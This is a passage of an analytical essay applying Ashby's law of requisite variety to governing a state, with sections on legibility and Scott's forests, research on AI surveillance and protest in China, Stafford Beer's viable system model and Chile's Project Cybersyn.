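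Delay also limits regulation, because many regulators, like the thermostat, respond only after the harm has begun. Sending the message faster sometimes helps, as when merchants used cables instead of messengers so that a port could prepare for a ship with a perishable cargo. If nothing can speed up the message, the regulation will be imperfect.

A daily total doesn't show this problem. A capacity of 360,000 bits a day is only 36,000 bits an hour over a ten-hour working day. If an invasion produces 100,000 bits of urgent news in its first hour, the ruler will need almost three hours to take it in, even if nothing else happens.

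A ruler may also have far fewer responses than the calculation allows. Suppose the ruler reads a 600-word file about each matter and then chooses one of 1,024 possible orders. At 200 words a minute, each file takes three minutes, so the ruler can get through 200 files in ten hours. Each choice carries at most 10 bits, so a day's orders carry at most 2,000 bits, less than 1% of 360,000. The ruler could do better by dictating detailed instructions, as Ashby's general does, but only if officials could tell the instructions apart and carry them out.

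Finally, the calculation treats disturbances as random. That may do for illness or bad weather, but some of a ruler's troubles come from people who want the ruler to fail. Ashby noted that in such cases disturbances and responses alternate like moves in chess, and each side's move depends on what the other has just done. He linked regulation to game theory, and joked that together the two subjects were the foundations of "the theory of How to get your Own Way".

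Opponents can choose the ruler's busiest days and the troubles the ruler has prepared for least. A code designed for a country where one person in a thousand is in trouble uses about 10 bits for each case and almost nothing for everybody else. If opponents caused trouble for one person in ten, that code would use about 10 bits for each of 5 million cases. The ruler's load would rise from 570,000 bits to about 50 million in a day, as much as if every citizen had even odds of being in trouble.

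## Can a ruler regulate less, or make society simpler?

If a ruler cares about every citizen's affairs, one person's capacity falls far short of what governing the state requires. Ashby thought a small regulator could sometimes hold a very large system steady, and he gave three ways to do it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. The regulator's owner can accept worse outcomes, enlarge the regulator, or discover that the disturbances vary less than they seemed to. If regulation stays impossible, the organism dies, which Ashby called "an extremely common outcome". For a ruler, enlarging the regulator means hiring officials or building machines. The other two ways need no extra capacity, so a ruler might hope to get by on them alone.

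### Accepting worse outcomes

Ashby called lowering standards a "somewhat trivial" solution, but a ruler would have to lower them a long way. Under his law, accepting twice as many outcomes reduces the minimum variety of responses by only 1 bit. That is a large reduction when there are eight possible disturbances, but almost nothing when there are 50 million matters that each have even odds. A ruler who can handle 360,000 bits a day would have to accept any outcome in about 138 of every 139 of those matters.

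What a ruler can ignore depends on what the ruler wants. Ashby mentions an economist trying to prevent a slump, who has to account for prices, the supply of labour, consumers' demands and the cost of raw materials. A ruler who only wants to stay in office has to account for different things.

| | Staying in office | Running a working economy |
|---|---|---|
| Essential variables | Loyalty of the army, the police and the inner circle; size of the largest hostile crowd | Output, employment, prices, supplies of food and fuel |
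| Disturbances | Plots, mutinies, defections, mass protests, invasions | Failed harvests, strikes, bank runs, shortages, new inventions, changes in taste |

If staying in office depends on fifty commanders, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning disloyal on a given day, the ruler faces only about 0.6 bits of uncertainty a day. The ruler still has to find out which commander has turned, though, and a disloyal commander tries to look loyal. If the ruler wants to set the prices of a million products, each equally likely to need to rise, fall or stay the same on a given day, the uncertainty is about 1.6 million bits a day, more than four times what the ruler can handle.

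A ruler who only wants to stay in office has less to do but also less room for mistakes. Ashby pointed out that a series of results needs its own standard of success. Winning on one of three lottery tickets is a good result, but being acquitted in only one of three murder trials is not. An economy can recover from a few bad decisions about prices, but a ruler loses office if even one coup in twenty succeeds.

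The two lists also overlap, because soldiers want pay and townspeople want bread. How much of the economy a ruler has to care about depends partly on the source of the state's revenue. A ruler who pays the army from oil exports can ignore far more of the country than one who relies on income tax.

### Finding patterns and making them

The remaining way relies on patterns among the disturbances, which Ashby called constraints. He thought that if the other methods fail, discovering a constraint is the regulator's "only hope". The constraint he chose to study was repetition. Suppose that one of eight kinds of trouble hits a country each week. A year can then unfold in 8⁵² ways (156 bits of variety), and nobody could prepare a separate plan for each. But eight responses are enough, because the ruler can reuse them every week.

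Ashby wrote about patterns that a regulator finds, but a ruler can also impose them. Suppose 50,000 villages each measure grain with one of eight local bushels. An official who wants to compare their harvests needs 3 bits per village to know which bushel each one uses, or 150,000 bits in all. If the ruler makes every village use the same bushel, the official needs none of those bits.

Fixed names and addresses let officials tell apart people they used to confuse, without reducing the variety of people's behavior. Identifying one person among 50 million takes about 26 bits, which an eight-digit number can carry. The ruler then knows where each disturbance comes from and can send the police to the right address.

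Censorship removes some of the messages people could use to discover a shared complaint and agree on when and where to meet. Fear makes people give up plans before the police have to respond. A ban on gatherings takes the ruler one decree and, if everybody obeys, prevents millions of possible meetings. But the state has to respond to each violation separately, so a constraint like this takes little effort only as long as most people obey it.

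### The cost of a simple forest

The political scientist James C. Scott wrote about such simplifications in his book *Seeing Like a State*. He wrote that officials wanted legibility, the ability to read a society from a distance. His first example is German forestry. According to a summary of the book, *Seeing Like a State Means Missing What Matters*, foresters replaced diverse old woodland with uniform rows of Norway spruce and judged the result by a single number, the amount of timber.

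A forest of one species planted in straight rows is easy to count, and the same instructions work for every plot. The first generation of spruce did very well, but the second produced 20–30% less timber. Clearing the old woodland had destroyed a complex web of fungi, insects, mammals and plants that seemed useless to anyone counting only timber.

In Ashby's terms, the fungi and insects had also been absorbing disturbances, for instance by keeping the soil fertile and eating pests. The foresters removed variety they would otherwise have had to manage, but they also lost this buffering, which they hadn't accounted for. A ruler who abolishes village charities and local markets to make a province easier to oversee may likewise lose the institutions that used to deal with a bad harvest before anybody in the capital heard of it. The damage may also appear late. Spruce takes decades to grow, so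 the people who planted the first generation could easily have died thinking it was a success.

Unlike the trees that foresters count, people change their behaviour in response to how they are counted. When France taxed houses by the number of their doors and windows, because counting openings was easier than measuring houses, peasants built houses with fewer openings. The count then no longer indicated a house's size as reliably as it had before.

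### Does AI surveillance simplify opposition?

A ruler who wants to stay in office needs to simplify only the opposition, not the whole of society. *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (United States Institute of Peace, 2021) argues that digital tools help by making public life more legible to the state and by leaving protesters fewer chances to win over people loyal to the regime.

Much of the evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied whether facial recognition reduces unrest there. It compared 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news articles, with almost 3 million government contracts. About 28,000 of these were public security contracts with facial-recognition firms.

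They found that unrest leads officials to buy police AI. A prefecture (a district usually centred on a city) with one standard deviation more unrest in one quarter bought about 0.2 standard deviations more police AI in the next. Simply comparing places with more and less AI is therefore misleading, because a place with a lot of AI may have bought it in response to unrest.

The economists avoided this problem by using the weather, which officials can't control. On days when there is unrest somewhere in China, local weather such as thunder or heavy rain affects whether people elsewhere protest too. The economists used 18 weather measurements and the unrest in other prefectures to predict how much unrest each prefecture would have in each quarter. They then checked whether the weather had less effect where the police already owned a lot of AI.

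A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI cut the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter, and the same increase in AI and cameras combined cut it by at least half. High-resolution cameras alone had no effect. AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought made no difference either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better local government.

The weather in this design is close to random, but places did not get AI at random, so something else about the places that bought it could explain part of the result. The basic estimate for AI without cameras is also only marginally statistically significant. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

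A later study, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, presented at a conference in August 2026, supports the same conclusion. It used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their positions with the locations of 136,330 protests. Cities with facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone made no reliable difference to a city's total number of protests. They suppressed protests within about 200 metres, but some of those protests may have moved to streets 200 to 400 metres away.

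Both studies counted protests but did not measure their variety. If a town has a protest on one day in a hundred, learning whether it has one today provides about 0.08 bits of information. Halving the number of protests reduces that to about 0.045 bits, so the ruler has less to take in. But if the remaining protests are still about wages, land, pollution and police violence, the ruler needs as many different responses as before.

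Fewer protests may not mean a simpler society. Fear may keep people at home, which removes the disturbance. Or the police may identify organisers and stop them before a crowd gathers, in which case the state is responding to a disturbance that has already begun. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption* attributes more of the fall in protests to identifying organisers early than to fear. If that is right, AI surveillance mainly adds to the regime's responses, which people still have to carry out.

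In China, neighbourhood agents do much of that work by visiting residents, patrolling the streets and settling complaints. Guo (2024), in *Under Watchful Eyes*, found that more agents and more cameras are both associated with fewer protests, but that only more agents make a complaint less likely to grow into unrest. Agents she interviewed start each month with ten points and lose between two and five if they fail to settle complaints and prevent collective action.

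Agents may also skip patrols or send false reports, so a ruler who relies on them must regulate their behaviour too. Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, studied this problem using 51,611 procurement contracts, according to the Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026). Protests fell in cities that used tools such as GPS tracking and live photos to check on the agents. He argues that monitoring agents is cheaper than watching the whole population and more acceptable to the public.

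### Does the simplified society still produce what the ruler needs?

China's AI industry is so far evidence that a ruler can simplify society without losing production, contrary to what Scott's forest suggests. Beraja and colleagues found that firms with a police contract from a place with recent unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of almost half. Much of the new software was for commercial customers, and the firms became three times as likely to start exporting. Firms without contracts didn't seem to suffer.

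But companies that sell facial recognition are among the businesses most likely to gain from surveillance. The study didn't measure what happened to publishers, universities, or factory owners who had stopped complaining about corrupt inspectors.

Policing protest might also do less damage than planting only spruce. The foresters removed every species except the one they wanted, whereas a ruler can suppress political meetings and still leave people free to open noodle shops and invent new kinds of battery. That would suit a ruler who wants to stay in office and have a working economy. But it works only as long as politics and business stay separate, and the chat groups and clubs that could organise a strike also help people find jobs, suppliers and customers.

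### Do suppressed disturbances come back?

Constraints that people obey out of fear seem to weaken over time. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) uses two pilot surveillance projects in China that happened to coincide with two national surveys. New surveillance increased compliance at first, but the effect faded as people got used to it and reassessed the risk. Strengthening the surveillance didn't keep compliance at its initial level.

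More intrusive surveillance may also create opposition. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) reports two online experiments with over 1,000 people each. All respondents were told about the benefits of surveillance, and some were also told that the state uses it to monitor everybody, to repress particular people, or both. This made them less willing to support each of four surveillance measures, especially the more intrusive ones. Respondents mostly accepted street cameras, but support fell sharply for phone tracking. The respondents were mainly internet users under 40, and lower support in a survey doesn't mean that people would protest. A government can also increase support for surveillance. When Guo showed people an official message about how surveillance helps to care for children and the elderly, their support rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale.

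Hidden opposition is harder for a ruler to judge. Xu (2020) points out that dictators don't know exactly how hostile each citizen is, so they can't divide their resources well between repressing people and buying them off. Digital surveillance should give them better information, but people who know that the state is watching have a reason to appear content. Some scholars whom Beraja and colleagues cite think that open protest is also useful to the central government, because news of local unrest helps it learn what local officials would otherwise hide.

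Hidden opposition can also appear all at once. Many people will join a protest only if enough others already have, so a small event can set off a very large protest. An article in The Diplomat (2021) argues that neither the regimes nor the dissidents of Poland, East Germany and Romania could have known in 1989 how much participation would start the cascade, and that China's government is no better able to know it today. Fear had made millions of people behave alike, which made them easy to govern, but they could also all stop being afraid for the same reason in the same week. A ruler who had prepared for a few small protests at a time would not have enough police to handle so many people at once.

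The argument is weaker if the police can keep every protest small. The regimes of 1989 had no facial recognition to help them find the organisers of a first march, and a crowd that never forms can't reach any threshold. Police in Fujian province, in southeastern China, have patented an AI system meant to detect "potential mass incidents" early by combining sound sensors, cameras and official reports, according to AsiaNews' *Beijing is testing algorithms to 'prevent' social unrest* (2026). Such a system might notice a crowd gathering outside a bank, but it would have much more trouble identifying people who are still at home and would come out if their neighbours did.

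## What are Stafford Beer's amplifiers and attenuators, and what happened when a government used them?

A ruler who cannot simplify society enough can try to enlarge the regulator instead. Stafford Beer, a British consultant who had applied cybernetics to management since the 1950s, developed a way to do this, first for firms and then for a government. In *Brain of the Firm* (1972), he claimed that organisation exists to put Ashby's law into effect. A manager with few responses faces a situation with many states, and the organisation has to make up the difference.

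It can do so from either side. An amplifier is anything that increases the variety a manager can bring to bear, such as a trained staff. An attenuator is anything that reduces the variety reaching the manager, such as a summary. Beer called the deliberate design of both "variety engineering". In bits, the two sides balance when

V(manager) + amplification = V(situation) − attenuation

The two sides may appear to balance only because an attenuator has hidden the difference between situations that call for different responses. Beer wrote in 1979 that requisite variety is "not a matter of counting possible states, but of matching them" (quoted in Thomas, 2006, *Is the Viable System Model of organization inimical to the concept of human freedom?*).

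### The department store

One of Beer's examples is a department store. Suppose it sells 1,024 products, 3,000 customers come in every day, and each is equally likely to want any of the products. Each customer then brings 10 bits of variety. A manager who personally served everybody, at three minutes each, would need 150 hours to serve one day's customers.

Dividing the shop into 16 signposted departments is an attenuator. A customer who walks to the right department has made 4 bits of the choice, which leaves 64 products, or 6 bits. Fifty assistants act as amplifiers. They can supply those 6 bits by asking what the customer needs, and each has only 60 customers a day. The manager contributes nothing to a particular sale, so the equation is 0 + 6 = 10 − 4.

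The manager still has to know how the shop is doing, which requires another attenuator. A daily sheet that marks each department's sales as high, normal or low carries at most about 25 bits, compared with 30,000 bits for the customers' wants.

Spreading a manager's decisions does not always add variety to them. If the manager prints fifty copies of a rule that the shop accepts any return within a month, every assistant can act on it, but it is still one rule. The assistants add variety because they can give each customer a different answer, so a manager who forbade them to use their judgement would lose most of the amplification.

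Attenuators have drawbacks too, and these often fall on someone other than the person using the attenuator. A customer who wants a waterproof lamp for a boat may be sent from the lighting department to sports and back again. The manager's daily sheet won't show this, because she bought nothing. Opening only in the mornings would easily cut the store's load, but everybody who works in the mornings would lose out. Beer also counted plain ignorance as an attenuator, and thought it the lethal one.

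### How a government thins out what it learns

In 1973 Beer gave the Massey Lectures, a yearly series on Canadian radio, which he published as Designing Freedom. The third lecture dealt with government. A minister can no more answer every citizen than the manager can serve every customer, so a government has to attenuate heavily, whether or not its officials think of their work that way. These are some of the usual methods:

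| Attenuator | What reaches the minister | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| National averages | One figure for output | Which factories rose and which fell |
| Fixed categories | The number of people in each group | People who fit two groups, or none |
| Periodic reports | The position at the end of the month or year | Whatever began and ended in between |
| Surveys | Answers from a few thousand people | Places too small to appear in the sample |
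| Separate ministries | Each matter under one heading | Links between matters under different headings |
| Elections | A choice between a few parties every few years | Voters' reasons, and their views on single issues |

Attenuators can discard a lot of information. If a country has 100 factories of equal size, and half raise their output by a tenth while the other half cut theirs by a tenth, the average does not change. It therefore contains none of the roughly 96 bits needed to identify which 50 factories fell. Elections discard even more. A vote for one of four parties carries at most 2 bits, a tenth of the 20 bits it can take to record whether a citizen is for or against each of twenty policies.

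Delay can be worse than a loss of detail, because it can make a sensible response harmful. If booms and slumps alternate every six months and the figures arrive six months late, a government that reads of a slump will stimulate the economy during a boom. Beer suspected that organisations in general had this problem, and that they might take longer to carry out a change than the average interval before the next new technology arrived.

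Beer also warned that organisations were using computers on the wrong side of the variety equation. A computer that prints longer reports increases the variety reaching an already overloaded manager without improving the manager's ability to respond. The same computer could instead discard figures that need no action or help the manager compare possible responses. In *Brain of the Firm*, he called the computer a tool that might have helped managers cope with rapid change if they had understood how to use it.

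A ruler's control depends on where in the organisation each distinction gets dropped, and whether somebody has already dealt with it by then. Buying more machines is not enough, since a faster computer makes matters worse if it adds to the variety the ruler must handle instead of the ruler's capacity to respond. Attenuating more is not enough either, because a minister who receives one figure a year has almost no information to regulate with.

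### The viable system model

Beer's answer was a plan of organisation that he called the viable system model. Thomas explains that embryologists call something "viable" if it can exist independently, and Beer wanted to know what all such systems have in common. He first based the model on how nerves control the human body and applied it to the firm. In The Heart of Enterprise he tried to derive the same structure by logical argument alone.

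The model has five functions, which Beer numbered:

| Function | What it does | In a nationalised textile industry |
|---|---|---|
| System One | Does the work that the organisation exists to do | The mills |
| System Two | Keeps the working units from getting in each other's way | A shared timetable for deliveries of cotton |
| System Three | Runs the whole as it is now, sharing out resources and checking results | The office that divides cotton and money among the mills |
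| System Four | Looks outwards and ahead | Staff who study new machinery and foreign markets |
| System Five | Sets policy, and decides when Three and Four pull in different directions | The board, or the minister |

These are functions rather than departments or people. In a corner shop one person may perform all five before lunch.

Each unit in System One is itself a viable system with its own five functions. Thomas compares this nesting to a set of Russian dolls. A mill, for example, has workshops, a timetable, a manager who shares out the work, somebody who thinks about next year and somebody who sets its aims. The mill is part of the textile industry, which is part of the national economy. The office that runs the mills is therefore part of a working unit at the next level up.

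In *The Heart of Enterprise*, Beer wrote that higher levels should make "only that degree of intervention that is required to maintain cohesiveness". One reason was that local people absorb most disturbances where they arise, so the minister never has to deal with them. *Brain of the Firm* promises to explain why nobody can organise things down to the last detail, and why nobody should want to.

A boiler in a cotton mill shows how the levels work together:

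1. On Monday the boiler cracks, and output drops from 100 bales a day to 60. The workers move some of the looms to a second boiler and use yarn from the store. If they can finish the repair quickly, nobody else has to do anything.
2. The timetable shared by the mills (System Two) changes, so that the mill's cotton goes to one that can use it.
3. The drop shows up in the daily figures, because 60 bales is outside the range that the mill and its superiors agreed on as normal. The mill then has an agreed time to recover, say three days, during which the levels above leave it alone.
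4. On Thursday the boiler is still broken, and the alarm goes up to the textile industry. Its System Three can lend a spare or give the mill's orders to another mill.
5. No spare exists in the country, and a new boiler costs foreign currency, which the textile industry cannot grant. The alarm goes up again. System Four at the national level works out how many other boilers of the same age will soon fail and whether foreign banks will lend.
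6. The minister, in System Five, decides whether to spend scarce dollars on boilers or on wheat.

The minister deals only with the last step and needs to know only the price of a boiler, the price of wheat and what will happen without either. Other people have already dealt with the crack, the looms and the timetable, so those details don't reach the minister.

Some news cannot wait three days at each level, so Beer added a channel for alarms that go straight to the top. He called it algedonic, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. If the boiler explodes and the fire is close to the city's fuel depot, the minister should hear of it without waiting for the textile industry to meet. The channel must be used rarely, because if every mill could report every broken belt through it, the minister would have to handle the whole load again.

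Each level can reduce the number of disturbances that reach the one above it. Suppose 300 factories each have 20 disturbances a day, or 6,000 in all. If the factories settle 19 out of 20, the industries above them receive 300. If the industries settle nine out of ten, the next level receives 30, and if that level also settles nine out of ten, the minister receives three.

But the rates multiply, so the minister's load rises sharply when trouble hits every level at once. Suppose a fuel shortage leaves the factories unable to settle one in five disturbances, the industries unable to settle two in five of the cases passed up to them, and the next level unable to settle half of the rest. The minister would then receive 240 cases a day, 80 times as many as before. Local autonomy therefore protects the minister from overload much better on ordinary days than in a national emergency.

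The chain also depends on honest reporting. The mill that types in its daily output could enter 95 bales when it made 60, just as local agents elsewhere report patrols they never made.

### Project Cybersyn

In 1971 Beer got the chance to try this on a country. Salvador Allende had won Chile's presidential election the year before and was bringing industry under state control. By the end of 1971 the government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 of the country's most important industries, according to Eden Medina's *Project Cybersyn*, an article adapted from her history *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011). Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer who held the third-highest post in the state development agency CORFO, had read Beer's work and wrote to him in July for advice on running the new public sector. Beer arrived in November.

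The government had little equipment for the project. Chile's National Computer Center owned four mainframes, all in heavy demand, and could give the project time on only one. An informal American blockade and dwindling foreign reserves made it hard to import anything. But the national telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage, which the previous government had bought and never installed. A telex machine sends typed text over a line to another. Beer proposed using them to link the factories to the single computer.

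The team grew from 10 people to 35 by March 1972, and the project took the name Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy". It had four parts, which reached very different stages:

| Part | Purpose | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Cybernet | Telex network between the industries and the capital | Worked, and carried the government's messages in two national strikes |
| Cyberstride | Software to pick out important changes in production figures | A temporary version gave its first results in March 1972, while the Chilean team worked on a permanent one |
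| CHECO | A simulator for trying out long-term economic policies | An initial version existed in March 1972 |
| Operations room | A room where officials could see the figures and decide together | The team built a prototype in Santiago, which Allende visited at the end of 1972 |

The project as a whole was never completed, according to MIT's STS program. People usually remember it for the operations room, although it relied mostly on the telex network.

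### What the software was for

Cyberstride was an attenuator. Chilean ministries had relied on long printed reports compiled monthly or yearly. Daily figures would have given the government far more to read, so Beer wanted the computer to pass on only what needed attention. Medina describes this as a kind of socialist technology that "did not try to put the government everywhere at once".

Operations research specialists had to study each nationalised enterprise, choose which production figures to track, and set an acceptable range for each figure. The software then tested every new figure with Bayesian statistics, which revises the probability of each explanation as evidence comes in. It classified odd figures as a one-off, a lasting jump to a new level, or the start of a linear or exponential trend.

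Take the mill that normally makes 100 bales and suddenly makes 85. Experience suggests that four such drops out of five are one-offs and one in five is lasting. The next day it makes 86. Suppose that a figure this low turns up on half of the days after a lasting drop, but on only one day in 50 after a one-off. The odds in favour of a lasting drop are then

(0.2 × 0.5) : (0.8 × 0.02) = 0.1 : 0.016

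or about six to one. After one bad day the software would have bet against a lasting problem, and after two it has good reason to raise an alarm.

Reporting only unusual values can greatly reduce how much information a person has to absorb. Suppose the software tracks 3,000 indicators, each a three-digit number. Together they carry up to about 30,000 bits a day, which would take a person 50 minutes to absorb at Zheng and Meister's 10 bits a second. If each indicator follows a bell curve and the software reports only those more than three standard deviations from their average, about eight will appear on an ordinary day. Identifying them takes only about 80 bits.

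Those eight are all false alarms, since the example contains only chance variation. They are a minor problem compared with losing information about whatever nobody chose to measure. A mill could hold its output at 100 bales by using worse cotton or skipping boiler maintenance, and an indicator for bales would remain normal.

### The strikes of October 1972 and August 1973

In October 1972 thousands of truck owners went on strike to halt the economy and prepare the way for a coup. The strike grew to include 40,000 drivers, according to a text on the blog Afflictor, and cut off food, fuel and raw materials for factories. Factories acting autonomously could not handle this disturbance, because no factory manager could reopen the roads and every factory ran short at the same time.

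The government turned to the telex network and extended it beyond industry, along the 5,152 kilometres from Arica in the north to Punta Arenas in the south. Twenty machines stood in a command centre at CORFO. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Officials used it to find out which roads were open, where the government's trucks were and which places most needed fuel and materials. Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive by helping it react to many of the emergencies.

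In terms of Ashby's law, this mostly improved the choice among existing responses and added few new ones. Suppose that four roads lead to a town and strikers have blocked three of them. A dispatcher who picks roads at random will get one truck in four through on average. A dispatcher who learns by telex from the town which road is open will get every truck through, delivering four times as much with the same trucks. The telex supplied the "requisite knowledge" included in the fuller form of the law.

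There were also too many messages for one person to handle. If each had 20 words, a determined official reading 200 words a minute could have read all 2,000 in a little over three hours. But if each took three minutes to consider and answer, a day's messages would have taken 100 hours, or ten people working ten hours each. Allende had an amplifier in October because people at the machines could decide where to send a truck. Without them, he would have had to deal with all 2,000 messages a day himself.

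In August 1973 the opposition staged a second truck drivers' strike, and the government again used the network to find out which trucks were available and which roads were open. This time opponents physically attacked the trucks, buses and trains that were still running, and 20 people had died by the middle of the month. Information about open roads was little help against these attacks, and the network gave officials no way to respond to them.

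A few days before the coup, Allende asked for the operations room to be moved to the presidential palace. Medina can't say why, but suggests that Allende may have been willing to try anything. Reason's *Katherine Mangu-Ward on Chile's Socialist Cybernetics* (2012) describes officers finding the room inside the palace after the coup, but according to Medina it was never moved there. The armed forces overthrew the government on 11 September 1973, which ended the project 22 months after Beer had arrived.

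### How much can one interrupted trial settle?

The October strike is good evidence for the modest claim that a poor country under a blockade connected machines it already owned within a few months, and that officials chose to rely on them when the government was in danger. This is a harder test than a peacetime demonstration, since people in a crisis tend to drop tools that waste their time.

Cybernet's use during the strike is much weaker evidence for Beer's theory. The useful part was a telex network, which any government might have used in the same way without having heard of requisite variety. People typed and read the messages about roads and fuel, while the statistical software was for production figures. The simulator and the operations room play no part in Medina's account of the strike. Nobody can know how the strike would have gone if Chile had had telephones but no Cybernet, and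 the estimate of 2,000 messages comes from the man who designed the system.

The economic figures don't show whether Cybersyn worked either. Chile's output grew by 7.7% in Allende's first year, and production by 13.7%, but that was before Beer's team had built anything. Later the economy suffered from runaway inflation, falling copper prices, a lack of foreign credit and hoarding for the black market. A better system for running factories could have done little about any of these problems.

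Flores and Beer, who had started the project, drew opposite lessons from the strike. Flores still found Cybersyn useful, but decided it could not regulate problems on the scale Chile now had, or change the structure of Chilean society. Beer thought the government should extend it, and in December 1972 he drafted a report on using cybernetics to regulate distribution and consumption as well as production.

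Flores had the stronger argument, even on Beer's own principles. Copper prices and foreign credit depended on people outside Chile, so linking every factory by telex would not have given the government any new way to respond to them. Beer's larger system would have given officials more information about shortages in the shops, which might have helped them distribute the available goods, but it could not have produced the missing dollars.

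### Did it centralise power?

Some of Chile's opposition saw the project as a new form of surveillance that would lead to more government control and abuse. Critics in Britain and elsewhere, whose objections Thomas collected, attacked the model itself. John Adams, who reviewed a lecture that Beer gave in 1973, called the design "a fully elaborated and computerized model of a tyranny". He wrote that it worked for a worker and a minister just as it would for a slave and a master. Patrick Rivett asked who would control the controller. According to Reason's summary, the system helped powerful men make decisions, although the information came from workers on the factory floor.

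Beer saw his work the opposite way, and said in a February 1973 lecture that he was making "the maximum effort towards the devolution of power". He wanted workers to control the use of Cybersyn, and he helped design an operations room interface that did not require typing, so that people who had never used a keyboard could take part. He also recommended that workers model their own factories, since nobody knew a plant better than someone who had spent a working life in it.

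The timing somewhat weakens Beer's case. He made most of these proposals in the months after the October strike, whereas the plan of March 1972 had assigned specialists to study the enterprises and choose the indicators. He was arguing for something the project had not yet done, and it had less than a year left.

Beer's design still differed from central planning. A planner in the capital tells each factory what to make every day, whereas Cybersyn would have left a factory alone as long as its figures stayed within range. But how much freedom this gives a factory depends on how wide the range is. With the range at three standard deviations, the 3,000 indicators in the earlier example produce about eight alarms on an ordinary day. At one standard deviation, they produce about 950. Whoever sets the range and the time allowed for recovery can therefore use the same equipment to leave factory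 managers mostly alone or to question them every morning.

Peter Checkland had a similar worry, writing in 1980 that units in the model have only the freedom compatible with the cohesion of the whole. In the model, the top of each level decides what cohesion requires, and ministers can easily mistake threats to themselves for threats to the system. Adams made the same point by comparing Beer's clients to Louis XIV, who supposedly said that he was the state.

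In 1981 Werner Ulrich objected that Cybersyn might well help workers to be more effective but gave them no say over what they were working for. He concluded that the tool was closer to "managerial fascism" than to democratic socialism. Thomas answers that this ignores how poor Chile was. The parties behind Allende estimated that half a million families were homeless and that half of all children under fifteen were malnourished. More production would give such people choices they did not have, and Thomas counts the range of choices open to a person as part of freedom.

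Thomas distinguishes three parts of freedom, following the philosopher A. J. Ayer. People are freer if fewer obstacles stop them from getting what they want, if they have more to choose from, and if they help set the limits of the choice. Requisite variety directly affects the first. A conference guest who wants tea in the morning and coffee at lunch can get them only if the kitchen has both and she can tell somebody which she wants. A supplier with too little variety makes her less free, so in this sense good regulation makes people freer.

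That is a fair reply to Adams, who used the slogan "Liberty is Control" to mock Beer's view that liberty can be calculated from a system's objectives. It is a weaker reply to Ulrich, who complained about the third part. Malnourished families with more to eat may still have no vote on what the factory makes. Thomas says Beer's writings deal with the third part too, but the passage he relies on is about how managers come to hold their beliefs, and it gives workers no right to overrule the managers.

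Thomas's other defence is that the model is value-free, like a law of nature, and that its users are responsible for what they do with it. He judges the users by the philosopher Karl Popper's test, under which a state is free if a majority can change its government without bloodshed. Allende had sat in the senate for 25 years and lost three presidential elections before he won one. Thomas concludes that Allende's government was not hostile to democracy.

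The defence of Allende relies on elections, which were not part of Cybersyn, so it would not apply to a ruler who had abolished them and used the same design. Beer recalled that when he explained the model to Allende and came to System Five, he was about to say that this was the president's place, but Allende spoke first and said that it was the people. The model did not require that answer, and a dictator could take System Five and leave the other four functions unchanged.

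Such a ruler would face the same arithmetic as the minister with 300 factories. The minister received only three cases a day because people at lower levels settled the other 5,997 as they thought best. If a ruler who distrusted those people cut their discretion until every level passed on half of its cases, 750 a day would reach the top.

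## Can a person build a regulator more capable than themselves?

The manager in Beer's schemes only had to organise people and telex machines that already existed. In the last two chapters of his 1956 book, Ashby asked the more basic question of whether someone with limited capacity can build a regulator that has more. He thought so, as long as the extra capacity comes from something other than the builder.

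### Regulating directly or building a machine

Suppose a water-bath's temperature needs correcting 100 times a day for a year, and each correction is a choice between warming and cooling, or 1 bit. That makes 36,500 bits. Ashby thought the owner could probably make these corrections by hand but would find it inconvenient. If building a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of choices, the owner makes those once, and the thermostat then makes the 36,500 bits of choices, about 36 times as many. After the first ten days, the thermostat has made more choices than the owner made in building it.

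A thermostat works because the disturbances it handles repeat, like the weekly troubles that a ruler could meet by reusing eight responses. The thermostat can't mend a leak, so its owner still has to deal with anything new.

Sometimes people can regulate a system only indirectly, by maintaining machines that regulate it. Ashby imagined twenty men who have to keep 2,000 rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They can't adjust every control by hand as the weather changes, but if they become mechanics, they may manage to keep all the air-conditioners that regulate the rooms in working order.

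A ruler can do the same with a rule. Suppose each of 50,000 villages has a granary, and someone must decide each week whether to open it. Those decisions amount to 50,000 bits a week, or 2.6 million a year. If the ruler picks one bread price out of 1,024 and tells every granary keeper to open when the local price rises above it, that 10-bit choice settles all 2.6 million bits.

The other bits come from the villages, where each granary keeper reads the local price without having to send it to the capital. Ashby's air-conditioners likewise sense the room's temperature directly, rather than through the mechanic. The law still applies to every room and granary, but regulation is no longer limited to what one person can handle.

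### Design as selection

Ashby measured a maker's contribution by treating design as choosing one machine from all those that could have resulted. A buyer who picks one of three radios, an engineer who picks one of three circuits and a listener who turns a switch to one of three positions each make a selection of about 1.6 bits. He suggested imagining that the maker has to design the machine over the telephone. The maker's contribution is then the amount of information they would have to send.

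The measure applies to the act of choosing, so its value for the same object can vary greatly with the options available. In one of Ashby's exercises, a penny stamp consists of 15,000 dots, each with one of ten intensities, and fixing them all takes about 50,000 bits. But if the Queen picks the stamp from three finished designs, she contributes only 1.6 bits. A ruler who approves one of three draft constitutions also contributes 1.6 bits, however long the document is, and the people who wrote the drafts contribute the rest of the selection.

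Several choosers can share a selection, but their contributions have to add up to the whole. Picking one card from a pack of 52 takes 5.7 bits, so if one chooser supplies 2 bits and another supplies 3, something else has to supply the remaining 0.7. Ashby's examples of shared selection include a wife who picks a car after her husband has set the price limit, and a Roman general who left part of his decision to the flight of the next flock of birds.

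### Searching by halves

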